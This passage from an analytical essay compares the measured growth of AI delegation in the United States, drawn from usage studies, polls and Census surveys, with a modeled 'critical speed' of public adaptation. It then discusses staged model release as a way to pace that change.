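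These users kept some control. New users interrupted Claude in 5 percent of its turns and experienced ones in about 9 percent, so they seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in. Because they chose this themselves, their preferred level of delegation rose with the actual level, and no gap between the two needed to open.

How much a person has delegated depends on which decisions one counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning, such as what to build, and execution, such as what code to write. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. The division of labor is similar in a bank where managers write the lending rules and a model applies them to each customer. Managers who say that people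 are in charge and customers who say that a machine refused them could both be right.

Human review is just as hard to measure. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of the actions agents take through its programming interface have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic cannot see whether staff at the companies using its interface check the results afterward, so there could be more review than it estimates.

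A person who is formally in charge may also have too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, or 86 percent of the combined total. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same study, agents' hours first passed employees' hours in March. The March count includes fully autonomous agents and the August figure does not, so the agents' share grew by at least 36 points in five months.

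That pace, more than 80 points a year, is far above any plausible critical speed. But an agent's hour is not equal to a person's, and some of the agents do work that nobody did before, which is not delegation. An AI company's staff are also probably the people least likely to object. The figure is most useful as a sign of how quickly a workplace can change once its managers and staff both want it to.

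Decisions by public agencies are harder to compare with the threshold. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and Bick and colleagues count government employees together with everyone else, so neither source separates benefit claims that a model refused from those that an official refused. An agency could publish both numbers, since it has to keep a record of each claim anyway. They would be useful because a person refused a benefit cannot apply to a competitor, as a borrower can apply to another bank.

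### What people can see

The measures of delegation that are growing fast mostly cover uses the public can see. People know whether they use a chatbot, and they see colleagues and children using one, but they don't see how many companies send invoices or complaints to a model through a programming interface.

Changes in employment can be easy to miss. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is harder to notice because nobody can identify the people who would have been hired, whereas people who are laid off can talk to the press. 华尔街见闻 reports that junior positions at Anthropic fell from 27 percent of technical hiring in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, while the company tripled in size.

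Official statistics don't record this well either. Tabarrok notes that 2.0 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, compared with 2.6 percent two years earlier. A company that replaced ten junior hires with ten senior ones would truthfully report no change in total employment.

Even the bureau's basic count of firms is hard to follow over time. Willison points out that, following an executive order, the bureau has asked since October 19, 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Kent Applied reports that 24.6 percent of businesses said yes just before the change and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the two surveys after it, so the new name may have made little difference. But comparing 2026 with 2023 now means crossing two breaks in the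 series, so a citizen who wanted to judge delegation against a fixed year, instead of against last year, would have no official figure to use.

### The speeds against the threshold

In the basic model the critical speed is the tolerance divided by the adaptation time. Most of the adaptation times measured so far were between about two and five years, and eight years allows for some weight on old memories. The tolerance is much less certain. Pollsters record how many people answer "about right", but not how many points of delegation that answer covers. Three adaptation times and three tolerances give these critical speeds, in points a year:

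| Adaptation time | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 15 points | Tolerance of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 years | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 years | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The highest is 24 times the lowest. The next table counts how many of the nine critical speeds each measured speed exceeds.

| What is growing in the United States | Speed (points a year) | Critical speeds it exceeds |
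|---|---|---|
| Firms with 250 or more employees that use AI (Willison) | about 15 | 8, and level with the highest |
| Workers who use AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 10.1 | 8 |
| Adults who use AI (Bick and colleagues) | 9.9 | 8 |
| All firms that use AI, new question (Kent Applied) | about 8 | 8 |
| Firms that use AI, old question (Tabarrok) | about 3 | 4 |
| Work hours with help from AI (The FRED Blog) | 1.3 to 1.5 | 2 |
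| Work hours that AI saves (Bick and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0 |

If the public judged AI delegation by the number of people and firms using AI, growth would be too fast for it to keep up anywhere in this range, unless it both adapted within two years and tolerated a gap of 30 points. If it judged only by the time AI saves, it would never object under any combination in the range, because that time is growing too slowly.

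The growth of work hours with help from AI falls in between. It exceeds the critical speed only if people tolerate no more than 5 points and need five years or longer to adapt. With a tolerance of 15 points, it stays below the critical speed for all three adaptation times.

An adaptation rate outside the range would overturn both conclusions. If people got used to AI as fast as Stockholm's drivers got used to the congestion charge, a public with a tolerance of 15 points would accept every speed in the table. The public would eventually object to even half a point a year if people never adapted.

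The fastest-growing measures are of personal use, which is the least likely to cause objections because people mostly choose it themselves. The only figures on delegation by banks, employers and agencies are counts of firms, which are a poor guide to how much each firm has delegated.

### One series, year by year

The data on the share of adults who use AI cover a long enough period to run through the basic model. Suppose that nobody used generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that use then grew steadily to the 44.6 percent Bick and colleagues measured in the summer of 2024. After that, the model uses the actual figures. Suppose also that people at first wanted no one to use it, and that they adapt at 20 percent a year.

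In the first year, use rises by 25 points and the preferred level by only about 2, so the gap reaches 23 points. By November 2024, use is at 46 percent and the gap is 37 points. Growth in use then slows to 9.6 points over the following year. Because the gap is now so large, the preferred level rises by 7.7 points that year, and the gap widens by only about 2. The table also shows results for adaptation times of two and eight years.

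| Date | Adults who use AI (percent) | Gap, 2-year adaptation | Gap, 5-year adaptation | Gap, 8-year adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 0 (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| November 2023 | 25 (assumed) | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| November 2024 | 46 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| November 2025 | 56 | 24 | 39 | 45 |
| May 2026 | 62 | 24 | 41 | 48 |

Because these gaps and the percentages in polls are on different scales, we can compare only their direction and timing.

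In the model, the gap passes 15 points in July or August 2023 for all three adaptation times. The Pew Research Center found at that time that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had jumped. The modeled gap also rises steeply at first and changes little after 2024, much as concern did.

The match with Pew's surveys is worse between August 2023 and August 2024. With five-year adaptation, the gap roughly doubles over that year, from about 18 points to 38, but concern in the surveys did not rise. The summer 2023 date also depends on assuming steady growth before the first measurement. If most early users had arrived within months of ChatGPT's release, the gap would have opened and flattened sooner, which would fit Pew's figures better.

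The model also does not explain why opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026 in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. Use grew by 9.6 points in the year to November 2025, then at a yearly pace of 11.7 points over the following six months. But the model predicts that the gap widens by at most 2 or 3 points, and not at all with two-year adaptation.

The same calculation for work hours with help from AI gives a very different result. Starting from zero in November 2022, the gap in May 2026 ranges from 2.8 points with two-year adaptation to 5.0 points with eight-year adaptation. If the public judged by hours, the gap would be well within a tolerance of 15 points, yet most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

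One explanation is that they judge by how many people around them use AI, and another is that they look ahead. With five-year adaptation, a tolerance of 15 points and growth of 1.4 points a year, people who react to the level they expect in six years would object by the time the gap settled.

If people judge delegation by the share of people who use AI, their concern may not last. That share cannot pass 100 percent, which it would reach by early 2030 if it grew 10 points a year. The gap in the model would then be about 46 points, and adaptation would bring it back under 15 by late 2035. Over the same years, people could delegate far more of their work to AI without any rise in the share who use it.

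### What could change the speed

AI chatbot use may already have jumped once. *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (PPC Land, 2026) reports polling by Edison Research in which the share of American adults who had used an AI chatbot in the past week rose from 52 percent in February 2026 to 65 percent in May. In the model, a 13-point rise in three months would by itself almost reach a tolerance of 15 points.

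But Bick and colleagues recorded a rise of only 3.9 points between the first and second quarters. They found that 62 percent of working-age adults used AI at all, which is less than Edison's figure for weekly use alone. The two surveys must be counting different things, and part of the jump may come from how Edison counts.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It later fell somewhat as many new users arrived. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that existing models could already work more independently than people let them.

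The pace of delegation may depend more on users' trust in AI than on what the models can do. Because models can already do more than users delegate to them, delegation could also speed up without any new model. An employer could raise delegation in one afternoon by switching off the approval steps for a whole department, regardless of what the staff were used to.

Many users expect faster change. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Close to six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 percent over three years, or about a quarter of a point a year, which is below every critical speed in the table. Claude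 users know the technology better than most executives, but they are also the people most likely to delegate work to it.

The slow measures may be at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, in which case they would speed up even without a breakthrough. The share of work hours in which AI helps has been growing at a rate (r in the earlier formula) of about 0.3 a year. If that share eventually levels off at 60 percent, its growth would peak at about 4.5 points a year around 2033. With five-year adaptation, the gap would reach 15 points at about the same time, when AI was helping with 30 percent of hours. If the share leveled off at 30 percent instead, the gap would never pass 10 points.

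A year and a half of data is not enough to distinguish these two curves, but it does show that the current growth of 1.4 points a year is weak evidence that delegation will stay below the critical speed.

### Staged release

Developers have some influence over the pace through *staged release*, which means releasing a model to the public in steps instead of all at once. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes about three months apart during 2019 because it feared that people would misuse the full version. It has since defended gradual release more generally, as a way to give society time to adapt. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put rules in place.

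The argument for releasing AI systems gradually is a serious one. A flaw that shows up when a weak model has few users does less harm than the same flaw in a strong model that every bank relies on. Lawmakers write better rules for a technology they have seen in use. Public opinion is also better founded, since people who have tried an AI system know more about what they would be accepting than people who have only read about it. Keeping a system secret until it was far more capable would give the public no say before a very large jump in capability.

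While society learns to manage AI, people also get used to it. Suppose a new system would lead firms to raise delegation by 24 points, with an adaptation time of five years and a tolerance of 15 points. If the system arrived all at once, the gap would be 24 points and people would object. If the developer split it into four steps of 6 points, a year apart, the gap would reach 18 points and people would object only at the last step. With two years between steps, the gap would peak at 14.5 points and people would not object. Delegation would end up 24 points higher in every case unless an objection reversed it.

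Developers have staged their releases too quickly for staging to have this effect by itself. With three months between steps, as for GPT-2, the gap in the example would still reach 22 points. By the same arithmetic, three months gives people very little time to adapt, which weakens OpenAI's argument as much as the objection to it. Both arguments become stronger if developers keep following each other's releases with small improvements for a decade. No single developer controls that sequence, and a company that slowed its own releases might only let a competitor take the next step.

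The objection doesn't depend on a bad motive, because a developer who wanted to give the public time would follow the same schedule as one who wanted to avoid a protest. What happens between the steps can distinguish the two cases. If regulators used the time to write a rule on human review, or customers could still choose a bank that employs loan officers, the delay gave people some control. If the only change was that the new level came to seem normal, the delay mainly prevented an objection.

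Stockholm switched off its congestion charge before the referendum, a step AI developers don't usually take. A developer or a bank could likewise end a stage of delegation on a date set in advance and resume it only with its customers' approval. Customers would still be influenced by having got used to the new level, but they would at least have to choose it.
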